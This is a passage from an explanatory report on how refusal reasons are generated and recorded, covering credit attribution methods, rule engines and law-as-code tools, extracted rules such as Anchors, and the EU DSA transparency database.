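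*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) instead generates made-up cases around the applicant, gets the model's output for each and gives more weight to the cases closest to the applicant. It then fits a simple model, normally a linear one, to the weighted results and uses the coefficients to measure each feature's importance. In the first two-feature example, the closest cases would be people with one of the two problems removed, so LIME would give each feature about 30. These figures are a better guide to what fixing one problem would do, but they add up to 60 for a risk of only 40.

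LIME describes how small changes to one person's data affect the score, but a lender refusing an application has to explain why that person scored worse than approved applicants, whose files may be very different. Nair and colleagues reject the method because a straight-line approximation near the applicant may not hold as far away as the reference point. LIME's results also vary with the number of made-up cases and how the developer defines closeness. According to FinRegLab, use of LIME has declined, though some developers keep it as a baseline for judging other tools.

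Lenders also tried fitting one simple model to a complex model's predictions across all applicants and taking the reasons from the simple one. FinRegLab says lenders should not use such *proxy models* for notices. McBurnett and colleagues built a neural network with 30 features to predict serious late payment, then a logistic regression with the same features as its proxy. Among people whom the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the regression's was card use, which was not among the network's top four reasons.

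The lists of reasons differed for 95 per cent of consumers, counting those whose lists had the same reasons in a different order. Equifax also has a commercial interest in showing that the reasons should come directly from its own network. But the basic objection holds whatever the percentage, because the refusals came from the real model, and the proxy's reasons are accurate only to the extent that it happens to weigh the features in the same way.

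### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

After picking an attribution method, a lender still has to choose the benchmark group. Many versions of SHAP default to a random sample of the development data. FinRegLab notes that many lenders override this and use approved applicants, because the notice is supposed to explain a refusal. Others use all applicants. These options resemble the averages in the official commentary, except that the software now compares outputs of the whole model instead of points in a table.

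Nair and colleagues also discuss single reference points. Lenders commonly choose one with very favourable values on every feature, which is the learned-model version of measuring from the maximum. Nair and colleagues think a middling value, such as the median, is arguably more reasonable. A lender could also use the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant. That would show the smallest change needed for approval, but each applicant would have a different reference point, which the lender might struggle to explain to customers. The boundary between approval and refusal is also only an estimate from data.

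The choice of benchmark group can change which reason ranks first, even when everyone in the group has narrowly passed. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a random selection of people who had narrowly passed, the late payment ranked first. They then selected the narrowly passing people whose records the model's trees treated most like the applicant's. This group had payment histories closer to the applicant's and used 27 per cent of their credit on average, and credit use became the main reason.

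The reversal makes sense because a late payment cannot explain much of the difference between people who have all paid late. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that Shapley's formula gives no reason to prefer either comparison. A lender that wanted to keep a feature out of its letters could choose a benchmark group that shared the applicant's weakness on that feature, and the calculation would still be correct.

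### Grouping features into reason codes

Learned models often contain many features that record the same fact. In an example from FinRegLab, the applicant's largest attributions are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and all four are for late payments on bank cards or shop cards over the past 30 or 90 days. A letter listing these four features would give the same reason four times. The lender therefore assigns each feature to a reason code and adds up the attributions under each code. Late payments then total 0.7, and credit use totals 0.2 from two features. High unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy, at 0.1 each, are the other two reasons in the letter.

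Each feature should normally belong to only one code. FinRegLab suggests that lenders start by grouping features that developers derived from the same source, such as the average, highest and lowest card balance. Some lenders also look for features that rise and fall together, but FinRegLab warns that correlation is not enough to justify a shared code. In version A, a lender might use a single "employment and income" code because people in settled jobs often earn more. An applicant with a modest income would accept that reason without question and miss the wrong job length.

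FinRegLab says a lender may add up Shapley values in this way because they keep their meaning when summed. This is true of the total but not always of a group's share, because, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, the value of a group treated as one feature generally differs from the sum of its members' values. A worked example by Nair and colleagues shows how much difference this can make.

The paper describes a simulation of 50,000 credit card customers and a neural network trained on ten features to estimate the chance of default. The threshold for refusal was 25 per cent. One refused applicant had an estimated chance of 86 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the reference point. The table compares two ways of dividing this gap. The gap is measured in log-odds, a scale on which the model's effects are easier to separate. The paper gives figures for single features, which the first column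 adds up by group.

| Group | Sum of single-feature values | Value computed for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and amounts past due | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Age of credit history | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Credit use | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Balances | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 | 0 |

The two reasons that counted against the applicant stay in the same order, so a letter would read the same. But the figure for balances nearly doubles, and if the reasons had closer values, such a shift could change which ones are listed. A lender can avoid the problem by computing values for whole groups from the start or by using Owen values.

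Grouping also lets features that raise and lower risk cancel each other out. In the same example, the average card balance slightly raised the applicant's risk, while total debt, oddly, lowered it by more. The group therefore counts in the applicant's favour, and a letter based on it would not mention the card balance. This omission hardly matters here because the card balance had a tiny effect, but it would matter if an incorrect balance had greatly raised the risk and an unrelated debt had offset the increase.

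### Wording and direction

The lender next has to turn each code into a phrase. A neutral phrase such as "number of credit lines" is lawful but doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether to open an account or close one. FinRegLab recommends first plotting how the model's output changes with each feature. Default risk is often lowest for people who use a moderate amount of their credit and higher for those who use very little or a lot. In that case, "credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant whose low usage hurt their score.

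One solution is to constrain the model so that a feature can move the score in only one direction. For example, more late payments can never improve a score. Nair and colleagues think credit models should always obey such constraints where expert knowledge supports them. FinRegLab is more cautious, because a constraint can make predictions worse when the real relationship changes direction. A lender can instead give the model separate features for too little credit and too much credit, each with its own reason phrase.

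Nair and colleagues also object to models whose output moves in jumps, such as decision trees and scorecards with bands. In version A, passing the one-year mark in a job adds 10 points overnight. They doubt that a lender can justify such a gap between two nearly identical people. The jump might still help someone looking for an error, because "less than 12 months" is easier to check against one's own job history than a smooth curve.

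Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes how the American lender automates this stage. Upstart adds up SHAP values within groups of similar features and ranks the groups. It then scores how well a phrase such as "balances too high" fits the applicant's figures, and switches to another phrase if the fit is poor. If not supplying savings data counted against an applicant, the notice cites a "lack of information" instead of implying that the savings were too small. Upstart was also developing software to sort features into groups by meaning, with a language model to draft the phrases and a person to revise them. The language model drafts wording for a whole group of features before any particular refusal, so it does not choose an individual applicant's reasons.

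A more detailed reason can mislead the reader. FinRegLab gives the example of "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", which would alert someone who had never missed a mortgage payment to an error in their file. But another borrower might start paying the mortgage before everything else, even though late payments on other loans would have hurt the score just as much. Some lenders therefore write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts", which gives better advice when the file is correct but makes errors harder to spot.

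"Unacceptable debt-to-income ratio" doesn't tell an applicant whether the debt or the income was the problem. The two figures may also come from different sources, so an applicant who suspects an error may not know whom to contact. Some lenders keep debt and income as separate features for this reason. FinRegLab found that few lenders test the wording of their reasons on customers. Some lenders have asked the CFPB for a longer list of sample reasons, while others prefer to stay free to write their own.

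The lender finally sorts the codes and prints the top four or five. This limit keeps the list short and works well when the next reason is trivial. When a model draws on hundreds of features, however, the omitted codes may together account for much of the gap. The reasons an applicant sees then depend heavily on how the lender groups features into codes. If the lender measures one subject in a dozen ways, a dozen small attributions can add up under one code, while a single feature such as job length is ranked on its own attribution.

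### What the list leaves out

A lender can carry out all of these steps correctly and still send a letter that would not help the applicant in the invented case. (Whether the attributions match the model's behaviour, and stay stable when the lender repeats the calculation, has to be tested separately.) This is partly because the letter omits information the lender already has. FinRegLab's example shows the working table behind a notice, with columns for the feature, its value, its attribution and the reason code. One row records unsecured debt of $124,057.99, and another records credit use at 101 per cent. The letter includes only the last column, which reads "Unsecured balances too high" and "Credit utilization too high". If it had included the values, an applicant who owed $12,000 would have seen immediately that the debt figure was wrong.

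Adding the attributions to the letter would not have revealed the mistake in version A, because the software does not check the recorded values. It would have computed an accurate share for a job length that belonged to somebody else.

The list doesn't show where the values came from either. FinRegLab mentions that lenders could name the source and date of the data even where the law doesn't require it. This is harder when a reason code combines features from several sources. To do it in version A, the lender would have needed to keep the link between "months in current job" and the payroll file through every stage of grouping and wording.

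A ranking also does not show how the reasons work together. In the two-feature examples, fixing either problem would have been enough for one applicant, while the other needed to fix both. Their attributions were identical, so printing the numbers would not have distinguished them. To show the difference, the lender would have to run the model again with one problem removed and report the result, which is a counterfactual statement rather than a ranked factor.

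The letter usually omits the sizes of the attributions as well. Late payments at 0.7 and a bankruptcy at 0.1 appear as two lines, and the reader can tell only which is listed first. The letter also omits the distance to the threshold, so two lenders could send identical letters even if the applicant is much closer to approval at one of them. If the stricter lender measures from the maximum, it names card use, missed payments and income, as the lender in version A did. But in version A the applicant is 5 points short, and proof of the 19 months would secure the loan. At the stricter lender the applicant is 70 points short, and even full marks for job length would leave a gap of 50.

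## How rule references are produced

A refusal letter that cites a rule could come from three different processes. In version B of the invented case, a rule engine tested the applicant's file against clause 4.2, and the lender copied the clause number from the engine's log. Another lender might refuse the applicant with a learned model, then use separate software to find a simple rule that fits the model's decisions on similar people. Or a caseworker or a language model might reach a result and name a clause that supports it. The letters could look almost the same, but only in the first process is the cited rule certain to be the reason for the refusal.

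### What a rule engine records

Each time a rule engine uses a fact or a condition, it can write a line to a log, or *trace*. For version B, the trace might contain:

```
policy version 2026-03
1  employer_start_date (payroll file)    7 months before application
2  months_in_job = 7                     computed from line 1
3  clause 3.1   age >= 18                met, continue
4  clause 4.2   months_in_job >= 12      not met, refuse and stop
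```

The engine loads the start date, calculates the months since then, passes the applicant on age and refuses on job length. A template then turns line 4 of the trace into the sentence in the letter. The trace necessarily matches the code because the step that produced the refusal also wrote the line. Anyone with access to the engine can confirm this by changing the 7 to 19 and running the case again.

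The engine only executes `months_in_job >= 12`. "Clause 4.2" is a label that a programmer attached to that condition. If the lender cut the minimum in clause 4.2 to 6 months and nobody changed the code, the engine would keep refusing applicants with 11 months in their job and citing clause 4.2, even though they now meet it.

An engine that stops at the first failed condition also does not test later ones. An applicant who got the 7 corrected could then receive a second refusal under clause 5.1, which was not in the first trace.

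Many organisations write their rules as decision tables, which staff can read without knowing a programming language. The usual standard is Decision Model and Notation (DMN), published by the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. Each row is a rule, and a dash means that any value will do. For version B, a table might look like this:

| Row | Months in job | Missed payments | Result | Clause |
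|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 12 | – | Refuse | 4.2 |
| 2 | 12 or more | over 3 | Refuse | 5.1 |
| 3 | 12 or more | 3 or fewer | Approve | |

With 7 months on file, the applicant matches row 1; with 19, they would match row 3. Every DMN table has a *hit policy*, which sets what happens when a case matches several rows. Under "unique", the policy used here, rows must not overlap. Under "first", the engine uses the matching row nearest the top. If row 2 applied regardless of job length, someone with 7 months and four missed payments would match two rows. A "first" table would then return only clause 4.2, so the reason in the letter would depend on the order of the rows.

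A case may also match no rule, or match rules that contradict each other. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes an algorithm that handles both. If no rule applies, it reports that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations. If rules apply but the facts satisfy none of them, it returns "undecided" and asks the user for missing information. If the facts satisfy contradictory rules, it returns "contradictory" and lists those rules. An engine that refuses by default in all these situations would give the applicant much less information.

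A condition may also depend on a score from a learned model. The log line "clause 2.1: score 60, minimum 65, refuse" would accurately describe the last step, but the applicant would still need attributions or something similar to learn why the score was 60.

### Law written as code

Governments use similar software to calculate taxes and benefits. OpenFisca is an open-source platform for turning legislation into code. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, lists economists, developers and administrations among OpenFisca's intended users. It also mentions a French simulator that shows people which benefits they might get.

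In OpenFisca, each quantity has a formula and a field for references to the law. For example, the documentation includes a flat tax that multiplies a month's salary by 0.25. OpenFisca can print a trace of a quantity's value and the values it depended on. The trace goes one level down unless the user asks for more. On version B, the first level below the refusal would show the 7, and the second would show the payroll start date. Another setting shortens the trace by leaving out anything with a value of 0, but this could hide the one fact that mattered to somebody with no recorded income.

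Catala is a programming language for law. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe how a programmer and a lawyer work through a statute together and put the code for each paragraph directly beneath it. When a test case runs, the log records where in the statute each definition the program used comes from.

Catala also copies the way statutes handle exceptions. Laws usually state a general rule first and qualify it later, sometimes many pages later. Merigoux and colleagues take their main example from section 121 of the US tax code, under which people who sell their home can leave up to $250,000 of the gain out of their income. A later paragraph replaces that figure with $500,000 for married couples who meet certain conditions. In Catala's underlying notation, a definition has the form

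> ⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | c :– v ⟩

where *v* is the general value, *c* is the condition for it, and *e₁* to *eₙ* are the exceptions. The program looks at the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, since either the programmer or the legislature has made a mistake. If none applies, the program uses *v* when *c* is true and returns nothing when *c* is false.

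Suppose the lending policy in version B had a clause 4.3 that waived the 12-month minimum in clause 4.2 for people whose employer had changed its name. This exception would have covered the applicant even with 7 months on file. But the engine could apply it only if a field recorded the name change. Without that field, the engine would apply the general rule in clause 4.2. A log that listed only the definitions used would then include clause 4.2 without showing that clause 4.3 existed.

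Exceptions are also easy to miss because they may be in another law. *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a testing tool for Catala programs, gives the example of a base rule in a tax code whose exception for large families is in a family code.

### Coded rules that were wrong

Merigoux and colleagues found such a gap in OpenFisca. French family benefits are lower for households above an income cap, but article L755-12 of the Social Security Code lifts the cap for families with one child in overseas territories. OpenFisca's code omitted this exception. A trace for one of these families would have faithfully listed its income, the cap and the reduced payment, but not the article that entitled it to more.

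The error was found because a second team coded the same law. They first compared their program's results with those of the official simulator, which uses OpenFisca, and found no difference in the cases they tried. They discovered the missing exemption only when they read OpenFisca's 365 lines of code for these benefits. OpenFisca's developers then corrected the error.

Benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the software behind the government's Robodebt scheme took yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. Unless the person could supply evidence such as old payslips, the government might demand repayment. A trace could have recorded every step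 of this calculation correctly, but the rule itself was wrong because the law required the person's actual fortnightly income. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated this way for a former student, Deanna Amato, was not valid.

People may not know there is a coded rule to question. The White House guidance mentioned earlier describes a lawyer whose older, disabled client lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The lawyer could not work out why until a witness at a court hearing revealed that the state had adopted a new algorithm to decide who was eligible.

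Some mistakes arise when programmers translate the law into code. Merigoux and colleagues report that lawyers in French agencies write a specification in ordinary language, which programmers then turn into code, often without looking at the statute again. Catala is meant to let lawyers check the code directly, but a small test suggests that this is not easy. Eighteen law students with no programming experience read a short Catala program with a deliberate error, a "less than or equal to" sign switched to "greater than or equal to". After a question session, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this encouraging after a two-hour course, but it is still a reason not to rely on reading alone, because the same error in version B would refuse everyone with more than 12 months in their job.

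### Dates and vague terms

Legal amounts change over time, so OpenFisca stores them with their starting dates. In OpenFisca's *legislation parameters*, a sample benefit is worth 1,000 from 1993 and 1,500 from 2010, with a reference to the law beside the newer figure. The program looks up the amount for the period in question, so programmers can add a new tax rate without changing the formula, as OpenFisca's *legislation evolutions* advises.

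The amounts in a rule may be easier to get right than the provisions on when it applies. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) coded the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Bae compared the results with what 1,677 listed companies had stated in 10,901 annual reports. Korea introduced new revenue ceilings in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. That provision is in the addenda, a list of notes after the main text of the law that also keeps provisions long after they expire.

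Adding the transitional provision to the coded rule raised its agreement with the reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83 to 86 per cent to 89 or 90 per cent. By contrast, applying the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years hardly changed how well the size test matched the reports. A rule reference such as "not a small enterprise: revenue above the Annex 1 ceiling" would therefore have accurately recorded what the code without the provision did, with the right ceiling for the year, and still been wrong for a company that the provision protected.

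People can agree on which provision applies and still disagree about what it means. Korean law normally gives a company that outgrows the ceilings three more years of small-enterprise status. The transitional provision could mean either that protected companies get those years after March 2018 or that they never get them. Bae found no official ruling on the point. The companies' reports fit the stricter reading in 130 of the 189 cases where it mattered. This is evidence of practice, but a court might still decide otherwise. Code based on either reading could log the same article number, so a company that received only the reference could not tell which reading the programmer had chosen.

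An old decision can be checked only if the organisation has kept the version of the rules it used at the time. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends version control and thorough records for American government systems, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. The policy version at the top of the trace for version B serves this purpose.

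Vague terms cause a different problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that only prescriptive rules are easy to turn into code and that provisions requiring judgment need a human decision maker. Suppose clause 4.2 required "stable employment" instead of 12 months. A programmer could define stable as 12 months, but that would decide a question the policy left open. Or the system could ask a caseworker to tick "stable" or "not stable". The trace would then read "stable_employment = no, refuse" but omit the real reason, which is why the caseworker ticked "not stable".

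Coding the rule as a fixed number would also stop it from changing as people's judgment changes. Bae looked at German decisions on whether hospitals may perform procedures with a minimum yearly volume. Insurers can exclude a hospital if there are "justified substantial doubts" about its numbers. Among hospital sites below the minimum volume, the share that kept their entitlement rose from 34 to 64 per cent within four years of decisions.

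### Rules extracted from a learned model

Some learned models, such as decision trees, already consist of rules. Each path through a tree is a chain of conditions that ends in a result, so a lender could print the applicant's path as if it were a policy clause. The path accurately records what the tree did, but it may include conditions that made no difference. Suppose a tree first checks whether job length is under 12 months. If it is, the tree then checks whether income is under 2,500, but refuses the applicant either way. The path for the applicant in the invented case reads "job under 12 months and income under 2,500", although income did not affect the refusal.

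Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, searched for such surplus conditions in trees they trained on public datasets. They could analyse 175 classification trees from one popular library within an hour per tree, and all of these had at least one condition that was unnecessary because another path gave the same result. On average, about a third of the conditions in a tree were unnecessary for this reason. Trees from software that looks for the best possible tree had fewer unnecessary conditions.

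With models that are not made of readable rules, the lender needs software to find one. *Anchors*, a widely used method, looks for a few facts about the applicant that are almost enough on their own to produce the result, whatever the other facts are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it with two measures. If *f* is the model, *x* the applicant and *A* a candidate rule that *x* satisfies, then

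> prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), for made-up people z who satisfy A
>
> cov(A) = P( z satisfies A ), for made-up people z in general

*Precision* is how often the model gives people who fit the rule the same result as the applicant. *Coverage* is how many people the rule fits. Anchors searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ at 0.95 and δ at 0.05.

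To make up a person for a table of loan data, the software keeps the applicant's values for the features in the rule and takes all the other values from a randomly chosen record. It then runs the model on the result. Suppose the lender in the invented case has replaced its written rules with a learned model, and the model refuses the same file. The search might produce these figures:

| Candidate rule | Precision | Coverage |
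|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 40% | 100% |
| Income under 2,500 | 52% | 40% |
| Under 12 months in job | 66% | 20% |
| Card use over 80% | 74% | 25% |
| Two or more missed payments | 81% | 16% |
| Missed payments and income under 2,500 | 88% | 9% |
| Missed payments and card use over 80% | 97% | 8% |
| Missed payments and under 12 months in job | 98% | 4% |

The model refuses 40 per cent of people overall, so the empty rule has a precision of 40 per cent. The software tries each single condition and finds that none reaches 95 per cent. It keeps the most precise candidates, adds a second condition to each and measures again. It takes most of its samples for the leading candidates and their closest rivals, until it can tell them apart with enough confidence.

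Suppose only the last two rules in the table pass. Anchors returns the one with more coverage, and the letter might read, "The system refuses applicants with two or more missed payments and card use over 80 per cent." The other rule is slightly more precise and would have pointed towards the mistake in the file, but it has less coverage because fewer people have been in their job for less than a year.

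This sentence resembles clause 4.2, but nobody at the lender wrote or approved it, and the model never consulted it. It summarises the model's results on made-up people, and 3 per cent of those who satisfied the rule got the loan. Nor does it mean that the applicant would still have been refused with 19 months on file, because the 97 per cent is an average over many different people. The lender would have to run the model on the corrected file to find out. (What such a rule proves in a dispute is a matter for a later section.)

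Rules with wider coverage are preferred because perfect precision is easy to get. In *Nothing Else Matters*, an early version of the method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note that a rule so specific that only the applicant fits it will always be right but tell people nothing. Rules can come close to this when a case is near the model's decision boundary. In one example from the 2018 paper, a model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his race, sex, age band and country. Applicants who only just miss a loan are therefore likely to get the longest and least useful rules.

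Anchors did better on loans from the website Lending Club. For one person, the rule was just a credit score of 649 or less. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, the anchors' average precision on new cases ranged from 93 to nearly 100 per cent, close to or above the target. Their average coverage ranged from 1 to 29 per cent.

Two people may receive anchors that contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this possible but unlikely. When Siala and colleagues repeated the experiments, they found conflicting anchors for every model and dataset. In the loan data, 1 to 9 per cent of pairs of anchors with opposite predictions could apply to the same person. The check covered anyone who could logically exist, so real applicants may encounter such conflicts less often.

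*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied a stricter test, using logic software to search all possible inputs for a counterexample to each explanation. Most explanations from methods such as Anchors had one, which is unsurprising because these methods only sample cases near the applicant. Logic software can instead compute a minimal set of facts that guarantees the result without exception, though this can be slow for large models. Siala and colleagues prove that a rule set made of simple "feature equals value" conditions provides such a guarantee directly, as long as its rules never conflict and contain nothing unnecessary.

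*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that Anchors can take several hours to produce a single explanation in some settings, mostly because it has to run the model on so many made-up cases. The paper's method saves time by storing the short, general rules found early in each search and adapting them to similar cases. This made Anchors almost nine times faster at explaining a small language model.

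### Clauses cited by people and language models

A caseworker who is uneasy about two missed payments may decide to refuse a loan, then search the policy for support and settle on clause 4.2. The clause applies to the file, so the refusal letter cites it accurately, but the missed payments led to the decision. If someone corrected the figure that made the clause apply, the caseworker might well find another clause.

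Language models that decide by reading a policy can produce the same kind of letter. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for sorting online content. A platform supplies its written policy and a post, and the model returns a classification with its reasoning. The platform can change its rules by editing the text, without training a new model. A lender could similarly give a general language model its lending policy and an applicant's file.

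When the model answers "Refused under clause 4.2", it has generated the clause number as text. A rule engine must check the clause's condition before it can refuse, but the model has no such separate step. The clause may have decided the case, or the model may have added it to a refusal that other parts of the file had made likely. A later section covers why this happens and how researchers test for it.

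It is simpler to check whether the model has found the right provision at all. Bae summarises two 2026 benchmarks that suggest dates are a particular weakness. One tested a common set-up in which software searches a fixed collection of texts and passes the best matches to a language model. This set-up retrieved the correct version of French tax provisions 0 per cent of the time. The other used 51,956 Chinese court judgments from around the time a new civil code took effect, and found that nine language models were strongly biased towards the newer law. If a lender amended clause 4.2 in March, a model might therefore apply the new wording to an application from February. Neither benchmark measures how often a model names the clause that actually decided its answer.

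Checking only the results can miss a wrong citation. Bae had language models write programs for the Korean rules. In an early run, one model received the current law without the transitional provision, which let companies keep their old status until March 2018. The input included a field for whether a company had qualified under the old rules, and the model's program used it to give those companies the ordinary three-year extension instead. This produced the same outcomes until 2018, but a reference generated from the program would have cited the wrong legal ground. A company relying on that reference could have expected to keep its status after March 2018, when under the stricter reading it would have lost it.

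Having a language model write the code once and a rule engine decide the cases has an advantage over asking the model about every applicant, because the traces are again faithful to the code and people can inspect the code before anyone uses it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes such a system, based on an extension of Catala. It cites an experiment on French tax law in which 88.8 per cent of the Catala code from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code follows the grammar of the language, but it may still misstate the law.

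The proposed system would also use logic software to look for contradictions, inputs that lead to no result, and impossible outputs such as a negative tax bill. These checks would catch some mistakes, but they compare the code with general expectations, not with the meaning of each clause. If the model misread 12 months as 21, the program could refuse everyone with fewer than 21 months in their job, citing clause 4.2 each time, and still pass every check.

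## What a structured reason object contains

A structured reason object can record both the rule behind a refusal and the facts the lender applied it to, whereas a clause number identifies only the rule. How much the object helps the applicant depends on which fields the lender includes and what its staff or software enter in them.

### A full record for the refused loan

The record below covers version A of the invented case, in which the lender refused the loan using a scorecard. The lender received the application on 11 May 2026 and decided it the next day.

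```
result        refused: score 60, pass mark 65       decided 2026-05-12
rule          Lending Policy 2.1, version 2026-03   scorecard version 7

facts               value    source              obtained
  card_use          90%      credit report       2026-05-11
  missed_payments   2        credit report       2026-05-11
  monthly_income    2,400    application form    2026-05-11
  months_in_job     7        payroll file        2026-05-11
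      computed from employer_start_date = 2025-10-01

reason codes  C01 card balances, C07 missed payments, C12 income

attributions  card_use -50, missed_payments -40,
              monthly_income -25, months_in_job -20
  method      points below benchmark
  benchmark   highest points available for each feature

would change the result (one change at a time)
  card_use below 80%          score 70, approved
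  months_in_job 12 or more    score 70, approved

human part    none before the decision
appeal        review team, by 2026-06-11, with proof of the correct fact
```

| Field | Who most needs it | Does it expose the wrong 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Applicant | No |
| Rule and versions | Adviser, court or auditor repeating the calculation | No, because clause 2.1 mentions only the score |
| Value of each fact | Applicant | Yes |
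| Source and date | Applicant and caseworker | It shows where the 7 came from |
| Reason codes | Auditor counting refusals | No |
| Attributions, method and benchmark | Auditor or developer | It hints that job length mattered |
| Changes to the result | Applicant | Yes, because 19 is already more than 12 |
| Human part | Adviser working out which legal rights apply | No |
| Appeal | Applicant | No, but it says where to send the proof |

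The start date may help the applicant more than the computed figure of 7 does, because they may remember that their employer changed its name in October 2025. A lender that stored only the figure would lose this clue.

The list of changes reveals the mistake only if the software tries a different job length. A lender might program it to suggest only changes applicants can make, such as paying down a card, and then the list would not reveal the wrong 7.

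The attributions need the two lines beneath them because an auditor who saw only "-20" would not know which benchmark the lender had used and could not meaningfully compare the figure with another lender's.

An entry in the field for human involvement can easily be true but uninformative. "Reviewed by staff" could mean that someone spent an hour on the file or approved a list of 300 refusals with one click. A more useful entry would record what the reviewer saw, whether they could change the result and whether they did.

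Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions for testing records like this one, based on four things a reader may want to do: explain the decision, know what it can be relied on for, reproduce it and challenge it. The loan record does badly on the second because it doesn't specify what the refusal leaves undecided. A colleague who finds it next year might read "refused" as "bad risk", when it means only that the data on file that day scored 60 points on one scorecard. A line explaining this would be easy to add. Brandes argues for the ten questions from first principles and has not tested whether readers do better with records that answer them.

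### Statements of reasons from online platforms

The European Union runs a public database with billions of structured reasons. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that host other people's content to send a *statement of reasons* to a user whose post they remove or whose account they suspend. Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also send a copy to the database. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this copy omits personal data, the content itself and the user's options for redress, which the Commission considers relevant only to the user.

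The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields. These are the main ones:

| Field | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on visibility, payments, service or account | Choice from lists | At least one required |
| Facts and circumstances relied on | Text, up to 5,000 characters | Required |
| Ground: illegal, or against the platform's terms | Choice | Required |
| The law or term in question | Text, up to 500 characters | Required |
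| Why the content falls under it | Text, up to 2,000 characters | Required |
| Type of content, and category of violation | Choice from lists | Required |
| Who or what raised the matter | Choice | Required |
| Automated detection, and degree of automated decision | Choice | Required |
| Countries and dates | Codes and dates | Start required, end optional |
| Link to the terms, and more specific keywords | Link, and choice from a list | Optional |

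The database rejects a submission that lacks a required field and returns a list of the errors, but it doesn't check whether the text means anything. In the Commission's made-up sample, the field for the facts contains only "facts about the decision", and the sample reply shows the database accepting the submission.

Suppose a marketplace suspended a seller because they had traded for less than 12 months. It could write "our records show that your shop opened 7 months ago" or "the account does not meet our requirements". Either would pass as a reason, but only the first would let the seller spot a wrong opening date.

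The Commission revised the schema on 1 July 2025 to match new rules for platforms' periodic transparency reports. It added categories for cyber violence and consumer information, among others, and removed those for pornography and non-consensual behaviour. It also replaced "scope of platform service" with "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Older statements keep their old labels, so anyone comparing the two halves of 2025 must first convert those labels. The Commission's conversion table lists no replacement for some of the removed categories.

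In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. Brandes reports that by 16 November the search page, which also covers about six months, listed 4.7 billion.

Fixed fields make it possible to compare far more statements of reasons than anyone could compare as letters. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million statements from eight platforms and concluded that the database is a useful tool for researchers and campaigners, despite its shortcomings.

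### How platforms fill in the fields

Some of the shortcomings come from the form itself. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure did not fit everything the platforms had to report. For example, platforms cannot mark that a decision targeted an account instead of a piece of content. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that they have to choose "other" as the content type and explain this in free text.

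The 2025 revision did not close this gap. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. More than three quarters of those from Facebook and Instagram had the content type "other", and all of these concerned accounts. Pinterest filed every statement under "other" and labelled almost all of them "Pin". This is harder to justify, because a pin can be an image or a video and the schema has a value for each.

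The most common category of violation in the database is a catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". This may be partly because it is nearly always true. Over 99.8 per cent of the statements studied in *Automated Transparency* (2024) relied on the platform's own terms rather than a law. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, observe that a platform removing a prohibited product can truthfully choose either the product category or the catch-all, and no rule specifies which to use. The catch-all also has its own keywords for nudity and for goods not permitted on the platform, which overlap with more specific categories.

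Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort the terms of 31 large services into the database's categories. The model used the catch-all for 21 per cent of its labels, often alongside a specific category. This is weaker evidence than the overlap in the form, because in a test sample a human reader agreed with fewer than a third of the specific categories the model assigned.

Other entries are valid but hard to believe. X, formerly Twitter, labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media, meaning content that software generated or altered. It also reported handling nearly all of them without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible.

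They could test the database further because platforms also publish totals in their transparency reports. The two sources should agree on how often a platform acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms. For the second half of 2025 they often did not:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
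| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
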